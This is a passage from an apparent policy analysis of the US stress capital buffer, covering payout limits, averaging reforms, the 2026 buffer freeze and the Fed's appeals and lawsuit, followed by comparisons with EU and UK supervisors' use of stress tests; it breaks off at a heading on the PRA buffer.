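Suppose that loan losses reduce the bank's ratio to 10.0 percent. It still has 5.5 points of its 5.9-point buffer, about 93 percent, so the 60 percent limit applies. Its quarterly payouts must fall from $2.5 billion to at most $1.5 billion. The bank needs a little over $3.2 billion to get back above 10.4 percent. If it pays out the maximum and retains the other $1 billion of profit each quarter, it will get there in the fourth quarter, provided its profits and assets hold steady. It could also end the limit at once by selling new shares.

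If its ratio falls further, to 8.0 percent, the limit is $1 billion. The bank must stop buybacks and discretionary bonuses, unless it cuts its dividend to pay for them. At 7.0 percent it must halve the dividend even if it pays no bonuses. At 5.9 percent it can pay nothing, although it still has 1.4 percentage points of capital above the minimum.

A bank's payout limit for each quarter depends on its capital ratio on the last day of the previous quarter, which it does not report until weeks later. The Federal Reserve expects banks to be able to calculate their capital position on any day, and to hold back on payouts early in a quarter if they are unsure of their ratio at the end of the last one.

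The bank must keep its buffer above the minimums for CET1 and two broader measures of capital, and the smallest of the three margins determines whether it meets the requirement. Some of the largest banks also calculate risk-weighted assets with their own models, and on that basis the buffer still starts from the fixed 2.5 percent instead of the stress test result. Systemically important banks face a separate buffer based on leverage. A bank that falls short on more than one of these measures has to follow the tightest limit.

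The Board can still waive the limits, but its power to do so has narrowed. A bank must ask permission to pay more than its limit allows, and the Board may agree if the payment would not undermine the purpose of the buffer or the bank's safety. The limit now applies automatically, whereas under the pass/fail system the Board had to decide each year whether to object.

### Two banks 0.2 points apart

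The difference between the two systems is clearest for banks that would have been close to the old pass mark. Two hypothetical banks, A and B, each have $800 billion of risk-weighted assets, a CET1 ratio of 9.0 percent and no surcharge. Each plans to spend $1 billion on dividends and $1 billion on buybacks every quarter, and each reaches its projected low in the sixth quarter. The only difference is that Bank B's projected losses are $1.6 billion larger.

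| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest projected ratio before payouts | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Lowest ratio after six quarters of planned payouts | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Result under the old review | No objection | Objection |
| SCB | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Requirement under the formula | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Capital to spare at 9.0% | $8.8 billion | $7.2 billion |

Under the old review, Bank A could have carried out its whole plan. Bank B would have had to either trim its request during the brief period for revisions or accept a public objection and, in practice, payouts no higher than the year before. Under the formula, Bank B has to hold $1.6 billion more than Bank A, which equals the difference in their projected losses. Neither bank passes or fails, and both can go ahead with their plans.

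The formula does not always treat the two banks so evenly. Suppose that both banks' actual ratios later slip to 8.0 percent. Bank A is above its requirement and faces no limit on payouts, but Bank B is 0.1 points below its own and may pay out only 60 percent of its eligible retained income. A difference of 0.2 points has again left one bank short, but the consequence is milder because Bank B can still pay part of what it planned and could remove the limit with a little over $0.8 billion of new capital.

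### The payout limit that could fall to zero

Bank B would have faced a much harsher consequence under the rule the Federal Reserve first proposed in 2018, because "eligible retained income" then meant a bank's profit over the previous four quarters minus everything it had distributed in that period. Regulators had adopted that definition after the financial crisis, when banks were keeping much of what they earned. By 2018, healthy banks were paying out nearly all their earnings.

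Commenters foresaw that a small shortfall could stop all of a bank's payouts. The example bank, with $800 billion of risk-weighted assets, earns $10 billion a year and distributes all of it, so its eligible retained income under that definition is zero. Suppose a new test raises its requirement from 10.4 to 10.9 percent while its ratio is 10.8 percent. The bank is then $0.8 billion short, which is less than a month's profit. The schedule limits its payouts to 60 percent of eligible retained income, which comes to zero. It would have to stop its buybacks, discretionary bonuses and entire dividend at once, although it had comfortably met the old requirement the day before.

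The limit was supposed to tighten gradually, but it would thus have stopped all payouts at the top of the buffer. The banks most exposed would have been profitable ones that had not retained earnings. This mattered far more once the SCB could change every year, because under the fixed 2.5 percent buffer a bank normally fell short only when its own ratio declined.

Commenters proposed several remedies, including counting four quarters of profit without subtracting distributions. That would have been too lenient, since the example bank could have paid out 60 percent of $10 billion, or $6 billion, in a quarter when it earned $2.5 billion. Another proposal was to restrict buybacks first, and dividends and executive pay only if the ratio kept falling.

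The Board chose average quarterly profit, again without subtracting distributions. For the example bank, that is $2.5 billion, so the 60 percent limit becomes $1.5 billion instead of zero.

The rule published on March 18, 2020, however, applied the new definition only to the part of the buffer above the minimum plus 2.5 percent plus any surcharge. At or below that line the old definition still applied, because the Board did not want large banks to face looser limits than the smaller banks that still had the fixed buffer. In the example the line is 9.0 percent, so the bank could have paid out $1.5 billion at 9.1 percent and nothing at 9.0 percent. The cliff had moved to 1.4 points below the top of the buffer. For a bank whose SCB was at the 2.5 percent floor, the cliff had not moved, because the line equaled the bank's requirement.

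Two days later, on March 20, the three federal bank regulators published an interim rule on the definition of eligible retained income, which InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2020) reproduces from the official register. The definition now in eCFR has no such line. Eligible retained income is the greater of four quarters of profit minus distributions and average quarterly profit. This definition applies however far a bank has fallen into its buffer, and to small banks as well as large ones.

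The table shows how much the example bank could pay out in its first quarter below the requirement, after distributing all its profit over the previous year.

| CET1 ratio | Original definition | Rule of March 18, 2020 | Definition now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3% | Nothing | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 9.1% | Nothing | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 8.0% | Nothing | Nothing | $1.0 billion |
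| 7.0% | Nothing | Nothing | $0.5 billion |

The wider fix made the schedule tighten gradually at every level as capital falls, but it also conserves less capital. A bank that has lost more than a third of its CET1 ratio, and that distributed everything it earned the previous year, is still allowed to pay its shareholders.

Because the rule uses the greater of the two figures, a bank that has recently paid out little may be allowed to distribute more than it earns. If the example bank had paid only its $4 billion dividend over the past year, its eligible retained income would be $6 billion, and the 60 percent limit would let it distribute $3.6 billion in a quarter. That is $1.1 billion more than it earns in a quarter, so its capital would fall while it was already short. The allowance shrinks in later quarters because the larger payouts reduce eligible retained income.

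A bank's eligible retained income can be negative only if the bank has lost money over the past four quarters. In that case, it may not distribute anything while it is short of its buffer unless the Board gives permission.

### From December to October

The rule set a yearly cycle that runs for nine months before a new requirement takes effect.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 31 | The date of the balance sheet that supervisors will test |
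| By February 15 | The Federal Reserve publishes the scenarios |
| By April 5 | Each bank submits its capital plan |
| April to June | The Federal Reserve runs the test and calculates each SCB |
| By June 30 | Each bank receives its SCB, and the Federal Reserve generally publishes it |
| Within two business days of notice | The bank confirms or changes its planned payouts |
| Within 15 days of notice | The bank may ask the Board to reconsider |
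| October 1 | The new SCB takes effect for twelve months |

Within two business days of receiving its SCB, a bank compares its planned payouts with the new requirement, using its own forecast for a normal year. If the payouts would take its capital below the requirement, the bank has to cut them. The 2018 proposal allowed only cuts, but the final rule also lets a bank raise its payouts. Any increase in dividends is then included in the SCB calculation.

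A request for reconsideration must be in writing and explain why the bank thinks the SCB is wrong. The bank can supply new information and ask for an informal hearing, which the Board may grant or refuse. The Board has 30 days to answer, but it can extend that deadline and can also delay the date the SCB takes effect.

Commenters complained that a bank would have to spend the summer preparing to meet a number it was disputing. The Board declined to allow more time, reasoning that a longer dispute would also delay the uncontested parts of the calculation. If a bank receives notice on June 30 and both sides use all their time, the bank gets an answer in mid-August, almost seven weeks before the SCB applies. The Federal Reserve (2025) announced final requirements on August 29, 2025. The Board decides appeals of requirements it set, which gives it discretion over the result that the formula does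 not.

The balance sheet behind an SCB is nine months old when the requirement starts and 21 months old when it ends. A bank may change a great deal in that time, so the rule allows the SCB to be recalculated. If a bank or the Board finds a material change in the bank's risks, finances or corporate structure, the bank must submit a new capital plan within 30 days. The Board then has 75 days to say whether it will recalculate the SCB, and it may run a new stress test. Until the Board responds, the bank needs permission for every distribution.

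One commenter warned that this would discourage banks from submitting new plans. Banks do have a reason to hold back, since reporting a change immediately restricts their payouts and may raise their requirement. But the Board can order a new plan itself, and not every change leads to a recalculation. When a bank plans a merger, the Board may wait until the deal closes so that it can test the combined bank.

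### Where the requirement still jumps or stands still

The 2.5 percent floor makes the SCB insensitive to risk for the safest banks. If a bank has a projected fall of 1.2 points and dividends worth 0.6, the formula gives 1.8 percent, but the bank's SCB is 2.5 percent. It could take on enough extra risk to add 0.7 points to its projected losses without needing more capital, and becoming safer would not lower its requirement. The floor exists because smaller banks still have the fixed 2.5 percent buffer and would otherwise face a higher requirement than some of the largest. Many banks are at the floor. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) listed Wells Fargo, PNC, Truist and Charles Schwab among them.

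The buffer is rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, so the requirement changes in small jumps. For a bank with $800 billion of risk-weighted assets, each jump is $0.8 billion, and a tiny change in projected losses can cause one or have no effect.

The payout schedule has larger steps. At each boundary inside the buffer, the example bank loses $0.5 billion of permitted payouts a quarter. At 10.4 percent, it goes from no limit on payouts to a limit of $1.5 billion a quarter. A bank knows where these boundaries are and has reason to stay well above the first one, so it will usually hold more capital than required, by a margin it chooses. The surcharge for systemic importance also rises in steps. A commenter asked for smaller steps to avoid cliff effects, but the Board left the surcharge unchanged.

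The yearly reset is the hardest part to plan for, because the requirement can change even when the bank has not. Each test uses a new scenario, and sometimes new models. The Board had already begun to phase in the largest model changes over two years, and it accepted some remaining volatility to have a requirement that responds to risk. Suppose the example bank's projected fall goes from 3.4 points one year to 4.4 the next. Its requirement rises from 10.4 to 11.4 percent. The increase equals $8 billion, nearly ten months' profit, and the bank has three months' notice. This would have little effect if the bank's capital ratio were 12.0 percent, but at 11.0 percent the bank would go from no limit on payouts to the 60 percent limit on October 1.

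That reset did not happen in October 2026, because the Federal Reserve (2026) had voted in February to keep existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that took account of public comments. On September 30, the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted a lasting change to make the requirements less volatile. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Board voted 6 to 1 to average results over two years. The averaging starts with the 2028 cycle, according to *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), a Levy Economics Institute policy note critical of the change.

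The note accepts that averaging does no harm when results fluctuate from year to year. When they move steadily in one direction, averaging delays the adjustment. The combined projected fall for the tested banks shrank from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, so for now averaging would require slightly more capital than the latest test. If projected losses start to climb, averaging will require less. In the example, averaging 3.4 and 4.4 gives a fall of 3.9 points and a requirement of 10.9 percent. The bank would have to find $4 billion in the first year instead of $8 billion, so for that year it could hold $4 billion less than the latest test implied it needed.

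## Has the formula worked as intended since 2020?

When the Board adopted the formula in March 2020, it forecast that required CET1 capital would rise by $11 billion on average, because increases for the systemically important banks would outweigh cuts for the rest. Governor Lael Brainard voted against the rule, arguing that it would let large banks run down their capital when they had already been paying out more than they earned.

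The two positions can be reconciled. The $11 billion was an estimate of required capital, while Brainard was worried about the capital banks hold, a good part of which exceeds the requirement. Under the old review, a bank needed enough capital to cover its planned buybacks through a recession. Once the Board stopped requiring this, a bank could face a higher capital requirement and still feel freer to pay out any capital above it.

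Large banks' dividends and buybacks broke their 2019 record after the 2026 test, according to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. But the banks have not run down their capital so far. They entered the 2026 test with a combined CET1 ratio of 12.8 percent, up from about 12 percent at the end of 2019. Strong profits helped, and a few good years are weak evidence of how the rule will work in the downturns it was designed for.

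### Most of the biggest banks are at the floor

The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists the current buffer for 33 banks, including the US subsidiaries of foreign banks. The averages below weight each bank equally.

| Group | Banks | At the 2.5% floor | Range of buffers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US systemically important banks | 8 | 5 | 2.5% to 4.3% | 3.0% |
| Other US banks | 16 | 9 | 2.5% to 4.5% | 2.9% |
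| US subsidiaries of foreign banks | 9 | 0 | 2.8% to 11.5% | 5.2% |

Unlike the fixed buffer, the formula sets different buffers for different banks. Deutsche Bank's main US subsidiary, with a buffer of 11.5 percent, needs a CET1 ratio of 16 percent, while American Express needs 7 percent. But among the systemically important banks, only three have buffers that differ from the rest: Morgan Stanley at 4.3 percent, Citigroup at 3.6 percent and Goldman Sachs at 3.4 percent.

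For a bank at the floor, the formula sets the same requirement as the rule it replaced. JPMorgan Chase needs 11.5 percent, made up of the 4.5 percent minimum, the 2.5 percent floor and its 4.5 percent surcharge. The old capital rule would have required the same amount at that surcharge, and the old annual review could have added to it. So for the five of the eight systemically important banks that are at the floor, the present system is at most as strict as the old one. Any increase of the kind the Board predicted has to come from the other three.

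That does not refute the estimate, because it averaged seven years of widely varying results and most of today's buffers come from the mild 2025 test. A proper check would estimate what the old review would have required in each year since 2020. But the prediction of tougher treatment for the largest banks does not hold for most of them now.

### The override of 2020

The Board went beyond the formula before the first buffers took effect. It had written the 2020 scenario before the pandemic shut down much of the economy. In June 2020 it still used that scenario to calculate the first buffers, but it also projected how banks would fare if the economy recovered quickly, slowly or only after a second slump. In the harsher projections, several banks came close to their minimum capital requirements.

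The Board then barred large banks from buying back shares in the third quarter. It also capped dividends at the previous quarter's level, or at average quarterly profit over the past year if that was lower. Wells Fargo, whose profits had collapsed, cut its quarterly dividend from 51 cents a share to 10. The Board extended the restrictions, allowed buybacks within an income limit in early 2021, and lifted the restrictions for most banks after June 30.

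None of this came from the stress capital buffer. The large banks held capital well above their requirements, so the automatic limits would not have stopped any payouts. Brainard objected again, this time because the Board still allowed dividends.

The Board had good reason to act, because a buffer covers the losses in one hypothetical recession, and the 2020 recession was a different one of unknown length. Yet the Board had just spent two years building a system that let banks decide their own payouts if they met their capital requirements, and it suspended that freedom in the first downturn. A bank can conclude that meeting its requirement protects its dividend only in ordinary times.

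### Why the requirement keeps moving

Bank of America's buffer was 2.5 percent in 2021, 3.4 in 2022, 2.5 in 2023, 3.2 in 2024 and 2.5 again in 2025. The bank's riskiness is unlikely to have risen and fallen in the same pattern. Goldman Sachs's buffer fell from 6.2 percent in 2024 to 3.4 percent in 2025, which lowered its required capital by $2.8 billion for every $100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

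The Federal Reserve's April 2025 proposal, *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, attributes such swings to the bank's own balance sheet and income, the state of the economy when the test begins, the scenario, and the supervisors' models. The bank controls only its balance sheet and income. The scenario matters a great deal for banks with big trading desks because it includes a sudden shock to market prices that the Board redesigns each year.

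A bank whose capital requirement jumps can retain profits, use up the capital it holds above the requirement, lend less, or sell new shares. Selling shares quickly is expensive because investors suspect that the bank has undisclosed problems. The Board was therefore concerned that borrowers would bear part of the burden of sudden increases.

Banks hold more capital than required to protect themselves. The Board expected steadier requirements to let them hold less of this extra capital and lend more. It also said the change was not designed to materially affect overall requirements. If both are right, the capital protecting depositors might fall while the required amount stays the same.

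### Asking the Board to look again

A bank that thinks its stress capital buffer is wrong can ask the Federal Reserve Board to reconsider it. Goldman Sachs asked in 2024, and the Board lowered its buffer from 6.4 percent to 6.2 percent after reviewing more information from the bank. In August 2025, Mondaq's *Federal Reserve announces individual capital requirements for large banks* reported that one bank's request was still pending. That bank was Morgan Stanley, and the Board cut its buffer from 5.1 percent to 4.3 percent a month later.

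A cut of 0.8 points is a large correction to a figure that the Board calculates to one decimal place, which suggests that the right of appeal is worth having. The cut also means that a bank's requirement depends partly on how well it argues. Only the bank can appeal, and it has no reason to contest a buffer that is too low, so nearly all the errors that appeals reveal will be buffers set too high.

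Reconsideration also does not reduce volatility. A bank may argue that supervisors misread its data, but it may not object just because this year's scenario is harsher than last year's.

### The lawsuit

On December 23, 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek public comment on major changes to the stress test. The next day, the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio groups still sued it, objecting that the Board set binding requirements with models and scenarios that the public had no chance to examine or contest (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Complaint Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve S.D. Ohio*, 2024).

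According to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted*, the plaintiffs conceded that the Federal Reserve's promised changes might meet some or all of their concerns. They said they sued anyway because they faced a January filing deadline and did not want to lose the right to sue if the Federal Reserve fell short.

In May 2025, both sides asked the judge to pause the case until August 1 so that the Board's reforms could go ahead (National Mortgage News, *Stress-test suit pause lets all sides fight another day*). The plaintiffs dropped the case on December 3, 2026, after the Board had finished its new rules (Hill 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). So no court decided whether the Board had been acting unlawfully, and the banks got much of what they had asked for.

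Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thought the Federal Reserve had conceded too much. Its *Federal Reserve Joins Banking Industry in Pausing Stress Test Lawsuit* (2025) argued that publishing the models and scenarios would make the tests weaker, less informative and easier to game, creating a false sense of security.

### Averaging two years

To reduce volatility, the April 2025 proposal would have the Board average a bank's projected declines in capital ratio from the two latest tests, add the current year's dividends, and then apply the 2.5 percent floor. The order matters for a bank near the floor. Declines of 2.0 and 4.0 points average to 3.0, but raising the first to 2.5 before averaging would give 3.25.

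The Board measured volatility as the average size of the yearly change in buffers, whether up or down. On data from 2019 to 2024, averaging results over two years would have reduced volatility by about 17 percent across all banks and 44 percent for the systemically important ones. The overall reduction is probably small because many smaller banks take the test only every other year, and the Board would still use only their latest result.

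The Federal Reserve also considered averaging three years of results, which would have reduced volatility by roughly 40 percent. It rejected this because the buffer would reflect old information for too long. A bank that had sold a portfolio of corporate loans two years earlier would still be holding capital against it, and a bank that had rushed into risky lending would not face the full consequences until later. The Board acknowledged that two-year averaging has the same defect to a lesser degree. After a merger or other material change, it would recalculate the buffer without averaging.

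The Board also declined to average only increases while letting decreases take effect immediately. It estimated that this approach would have lowered the average buffer somewhat and reduced volatility less than averaging in both directions.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, rejected certainty as an aim. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said, Banking Dive reported. Her objection is sound against a test that banks can predict in detail, but weaker against averaging results across years, which leaves each year's test as hard as before and only spreads out its effect.

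The Federal Reserve Board originally planned to begin averaging with the 2025 stress test, combining its results with those of 2024. The projected fall in capital ratios across the tested banks was 2.8 percentage points in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025, so the average would have been about 2.3. In August 2025 the Board said it would revise that year's buffers if it adopted the plan as proposed. It did not do so, and banks immediately received the full benefit of the milder 2025 test.

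### Opening up the models and scenarios

On October 24, 2025, the Board published for comment its models, its method of designing scenarios, and the proposed scenarios for 2026. SIFMA's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency, But Leave Key Questions* (2025) reports that six industry groups welcomed the first chance to comment on a year's scenarios but were still uneasy about how much discretion the Federal Reserve kept in writing them.

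Barr instead preferred a test with no direct legal effect. He thought a comment process would make the tests stagnate, since supervisors would have to consult the public before each important change. American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reports that he would compensate by raising minimum capital requirements for all banks and using supervisors' discretion for risks specific to one bank.

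Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute replied that this would abandon the Federal Reserve's move towards transparency, and that it was inconsistent with the law and with recent commitments to a federal court. The legal objection is weaker than it sounds, because banks would have much less ground for insisting on a say in a test that set no requirements. The transparency objection is stronger, because banks would still face supervisory discretion, now without a published formula.

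Banks worry more that the test is arbitrary, since a scenario written in private can tie up billions of dollars, while Barr worries more that it will become outdated. Bank of America's alternating buffers support the banks' concern, and the Board itself soon provided evidence for Barr's.

### The freeze

In February 2026, the Board finalized that year's scenarios and voted to keep every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said that waiting would let the Board correct any deficiencies in its models in response to public comments. The Federal Reserve nevertheless planned to run the 2026 test with generally the same models as in 2025.

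If the models might be too flawed to set new requirements, the same doubt applied to the previous year's requirements, which they had also set and which stayed in force. The best defense of keeping the old requirements is that banks had at least planned for them, so another year of them would do less harm than new ones that the Board might soon have to revise.

In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) dissented from the buffer extension. He pointed out that the Board's standard practice under its own rules would have been to update the requirements with the 2026 results, and he saw the "outdated levels" as the stagnation he had predicted. He also voted against the scenarios because the Board had made several model changes that softened the test without making others that would have kept it realistic.

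The freeze lengthened an already long delay for some banks. Eight of them, including Citizens, KeyCorp and HSBC's US business, did not take the 2025 test because they are tested every other year. Their buffers are still based on the 2024 test, which used balance sheets from December 2023. Those balance sheets will be at least three years old before new buffers take effect. Synchrony, which issues store credit cards, took the test in 2026 but kept the default 2.5 percent because it had never received its own buffer. Credit cards accounted for roughly $200 billion of that year's projected losses.

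Because the buffers were frozen, the June 2026 test did not change any bank's requirement. The banks' combined capital ratio was projected to fall by 1.6 percentage points, the smallest drop since the Board introduced the formula. New buffers would probably have been slightly lower overall than the frozen ones, so the freeze does not appear to have benefited the banks as a group, though individual banks could have gained or lost.

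The Federal Reserve (2026) explained that the fall was small because higher interest income more than made up for lower projected gains on securities and loan losses that were higher than the year before. The economist Juan Matias De Lucchi, in his note for the Levy Economics Institute, sees this as a flaw in the test. High interest rates bring banks more income, which supervisors count in full. They also reduce the market value of the bonds and fixed-rate loans that banks already own, and much of that loss does not show in the capital ratio until a bank sells them.

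The scenario also assumes that interest rates fall in a recession. De Lucchi describes a case it omits, in which inflation keeps rates high while unemployment rises. Borrowers would then default as depositors moved their money elsewhere, and banks might have to sell bonds at a loss. If he is right, the formula has lowered requirements largely because of what the scenario assumes, rather than because banks have become safer.

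### The final rules

On September 30, 2026, the Board adopted both reforms largely as proposed, with only Barr voting against. The Brazilian site TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* summarizes the main terms. The Board will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks a year instead of one, and the Board will count whichever produces the larger loss.

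The Federal Reserve will start averaging test results in 2028 so that it uses only models that have been through public comment. The 2027 test will therefore set buffers on its own. The Board expects the whole package to cut year-to-year volatility by about half without materially changing the total capital required.

Barr's statement on the final rules was harsher than his earlier ones. He expected the Board to end up relying on a test that lacked credibility and could no longer judge whether the largest banks had enough capital. In his March *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) had also opposed three other proposals, warning that together with the stress test reforms they would reduce banks' common equity requirements. If so, the Board's assurance is accurate for the stress test alone but omits the combined effect of the changes.

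Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at Better Markets, agrees with Barr that the stress test should not set capital requirements. He reportedly considers it an increasingly hollow exercise and wants the Board to use it to find weaknesses and press banks to fix them. Both critics want stricter supervision but would give up the binding formula. The banking industry, which sued over the formula, welcomed the new version.

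### Who the formula binds

Since 2020 the formula has strictly constrained banks, but it has constrained the Board much less. A bank whose ratio drops below its requirement automatically faces a payout limit, and no bank can negotiate a milder scenario. The Board, however, added its own restrictions in 2020 and skipped an update in 2026. In the years between, it decided how severe each scenario would be, which can change a bank's requirement more than anything the bank does.

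The formula is a Board regulation, which the Board can amend by majority vote after public comment. But the comment requirement and the courts have constrained the Board more than the formula itself has. The Board agreed to disclose its models while facing a lawsuit, and the reason it gave for the freeze was that the public had not yet had a chance to comment.

That kind of constraint mostly pushes buffers down. Banks lose money when a buffer is too high, and they have trade groups and lawyers to contest it. A buffer that is too low puts depositors and taxpayers at risk, but each of them only slightly and perhaps years later, and suing over that risk is much harder. A dissenting governor, a senator and a few advocacy groups have made most of the arguments on their behalf, but none of them could delay a rule.

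The formula made the Board's departures from it easy to see. Under the pass/fail review, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether the Board had gone easy on a bank, because it was hard to say what a normal decision would have been. In 2026, anyone could compare the rule's yearly schedule with the Board's vote and see that the Board had not followed its own procedure. Barr's dissent made this point in a few sentences but did not change the outcome.

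## What did European and British supervisors do with their results?

EU supervisors dropped their pass mark and British supervisors have lowered theirs, but neither adopted a formula like the one that replaced the public pass/fail verdict in the US. Both use the results to decide, bank by bank and partly in private, how much extra capital to ask for.

### How the EU dropped its pass mark

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervisors, coordinates a stress test of large banks across the EU. In the 2014 test, a bank had to keep a CET1 ratio of at least 5.5 percent throughout the adverse scenario, a hypothetical recession, or make up the shortfall. The purpose was much the same as in the American test of 2009. According to the EBA's *FAQs on 2016 EU-wide stress test*, supervisors used the crisis tests to identify shortfalls and have banks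 fill them immediately.

In 2016 the EBA removed the pass mark. It said banks had moved to "a more steady-state setting", so the test should look for remaining weaknesses instead. National supervisors and the European Central Bank (ECB) would use the results in their yearly Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, in which they score each bank's business model, governance and risks, and set its individual capital demands.

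The Federal Reserve, by contrast, began passing and failing banks only after the US emergency had eased. One likely reason for the difference is that the Federal Reserve was deciding on dividends and buybacks, which healthy banks want to make every year. The EBA's pass mark led only to recapitalization, which has little use when hardly any bank is short of capital.

The EBA also relies on banks to do much of the calculation. As it explained when it launched the 2016 test, banks project their losses with their own models, supervisors challenge the figures, and the method sets limits to keep the projections comparable. For example, banks must assume that their balance sheets do not change, so they cannot claim they would have sold risky loans in time. For some items, supervisors supply the projection themselves. In 2025 they kept each bank's projected fall in fee income between 10 and 30 percent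 in the adverse scenario.

Investors can still apply their own pass mark, because the EBA publishes the results of every bank it tests. In 2016 it presented publication as a safeguard that would let market participants judge how supervisors and banks dealt with remaining weaknesses. The latest exercise covered 64 banks with about 75 percent of the EU's bank assets, according to the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results*.

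### Pillar 2 guidance

The ECB directly supervises more than 100 of the euro area's largest banks. For each one, it sets two amounts of capital on top of Pillar 1, the minimum that applies to all banks. The Pillar 2 requirement is legally binding and covers risks that the minimum misses. Pillar 2 guidance is a recommendation and covers what the bank might lose in a severe recession. The stress test mainly affects the guidance.

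Since 2021, the ECB has set guidance in two steps, described in *Capital* (2021), an article in its supervision newsletter. First, it places the bank in one of four bands according to how far the bank's CET1 ratio falls in the adverse scenario. Each band has a range of possible guidance. Second, supervisors choose a figure within the range, considering the bank's particular risks and how its capital develops in the projection. In exceptional cases they may go outside the range.

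*ECB Sets 2025 SREP Capital Bars* (2025), from the automated news digest Particle News, reports that the lowest band after the 2025 test ran from 0 to 1 percent of risk-weighted assets and lists BNP Paribas in it. The 2025 ranges for the higher bands are harder to establish. When the ECB first used the method in 2021, more than half of the 50 banks tested fell in a band from 0.5 to 2 percent and three fell in the highest band, according to Risk.net's *EU banks get first taste of new stress test-driven buffer regime*. The ECB said at the time that it did not expect to give any bank more than 4.5 percent.

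The ranges overlap "to avoid cliff effects". Suppose Bank C's projected fall is just small enough for the 0 to 1 percent range, and Bank D's is slightly larger, which puts it in the 0.5 to 2 percent range. Supervisors can give both banks 0.8 percent, or even give Bank D less than Bank C if Bank D is better run. If the ranges met at 1 percent without overlapping, Bank D could never receive less than Bank C, even if the difference between their results was within the test's margin of error.

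The ranges can overlap only because a person chooses the number, whereas a formula has to attach one requirement to each result. The drawback is that a bank cannot work out its guidance from its test result, as the ECB acknowledged. Banks complained that the method gave supervisors too much discretion and could lead to different standards in different countries, according to another Risk.net article, *ECB's stress capital buffer still a 'black box'*.

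Supervisors have a good case for some discretion, because the projected falls are imprecise. The ECB's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025) recalculated banks' interest income with differently shaped interest rate curves, leaving the rest of the scenario unchanged. The most damaging curve reduced the banks' combined interest income by a further 0.43 percent of risk-weighted assets a year, before the test's cap on such income, while average guidance is only 1.1 percent. A bank's band may therefore depend partly on which interest rates the scenario's designers chose.

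### Below the guidance, above the requirement

Libnanews' *Banks* (2026), a report on the ECB's November 2026 results, gives an average of 11.3 percent for CET1 requirements and guidance in 2027, up from 11.2 percent in 2026. The total has four components, and the buffer component is estimated by subtracting the other three.

| Layer, from the bottom up | Average CET1 for 2027 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
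| General minimum | 4.5% | Yes |
| Pillar 2 requirement | 1.2% | Yes |
| Buffers | about 4.5% | Yes, through payout limits |
| Pillar 2 guidance | 1.1% | No |
| Total | 11.3% | |

EU law has automatic payout limits similar to the American ones, and they begin when a bank's capital falls into its buffers. Guidance sits on top of the buffers. A bank with these average figures and a CET1 ratio of 10.8 percent is half a point below its guidance, but no payout limit applies because the binding layers end at 10.2 percent and its buffers are intact. Its supervisors will want to know why it fell short and may take measures suited to the case. At 10.0 percent, the bank would be inside its buffers and the law would automatically limit its payouts.

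The Federal Reserve made the stress test result part of a bank's capital buffer, so a higher projected loss raises the capital level at which payout limits begin. The ECB instead used the result to set how much capital it expects a bank to hold above the buffer, so a higher projected loss changes that expectation but not the level at which payout limits begin.

Average guidance fell from 1.3 percent for 2025 to 1.1 percent for 2026, and it stays there for 2027, according to newmoney's *ΕΚΤ*, a Greek news report. The ECB (2025) attributed the drop to the 2025 stress test. Projected losses were higher than in the 2023 test, but banks were also earning more, so their projected capital fell by less. High profits also reduced the projected fall in the American test of 2026, although they might not last into a recession.

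The ECB could also relax guidance easily, without a change in the law. In July 2020, during the pandemic, it promised that banks could operate below their guidance and their buffers until at least the end of 2022, so that they could absorb losses and keep lending. The promise was less useful to a bank that wanted to pay dividends while using its buffers, because the automatic limits on payouts still applied.

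Supervisors also consider how accurate and timely a bank's stress test data were when they score its governance. After the 2025 test, the ECB planned closer on-site inspections of some banks' ability to run stress tests. The Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's capital plan in 2014 over the same concern, but the ECB handles it through inspections and scores rather than a single public verdict.

### The Bank of England's hurdle rates

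The Bank of England runs the UK test, and its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), decides what each bank should do about the result. For years the Bank compared each bank's lowest projected capital ratio with a hurdle rate, the minimum it wanted the bank to keep. The first hurdle was 4.5 percent for every bank. A later plan gave each bank its own hurdle, which combined the general minimum, the bank's individual requirement (called Pillar 2A) and its buffer for systemic importance. GlobalCapital's *New UK stress tests will boost capital hurdle over 6%* put the new average at 6.3 percent. Larger banks therefore had to keep a higher capital ratio through the test's recession than smaller ones.

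A bank that missed its hurdle could expect the PRA to press it for a plan to strengthen its capital. *EBA ST 2016 first glance at results* (2016), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, therefore grouped the UK with the United States as countries where the test was a binding constraint. It contrasted them with the ECB, which had just turned its result into guidance.

That description fits less well now. In 2025 the Bank judged the system against minimum requirements averaging 6.2 percent, compared with an average hurdle of 6.9 percent in the 2022/23 test, according to Deloitte's *Key takeaways from the 2025 BCST* (2025). Before the test, the Bank also told banks in *Stress testing the UK banking system* that the PRA would not necessarily require more capital from a bank that fell below its minimum plus its systemic buffer.

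### The PRA buffer

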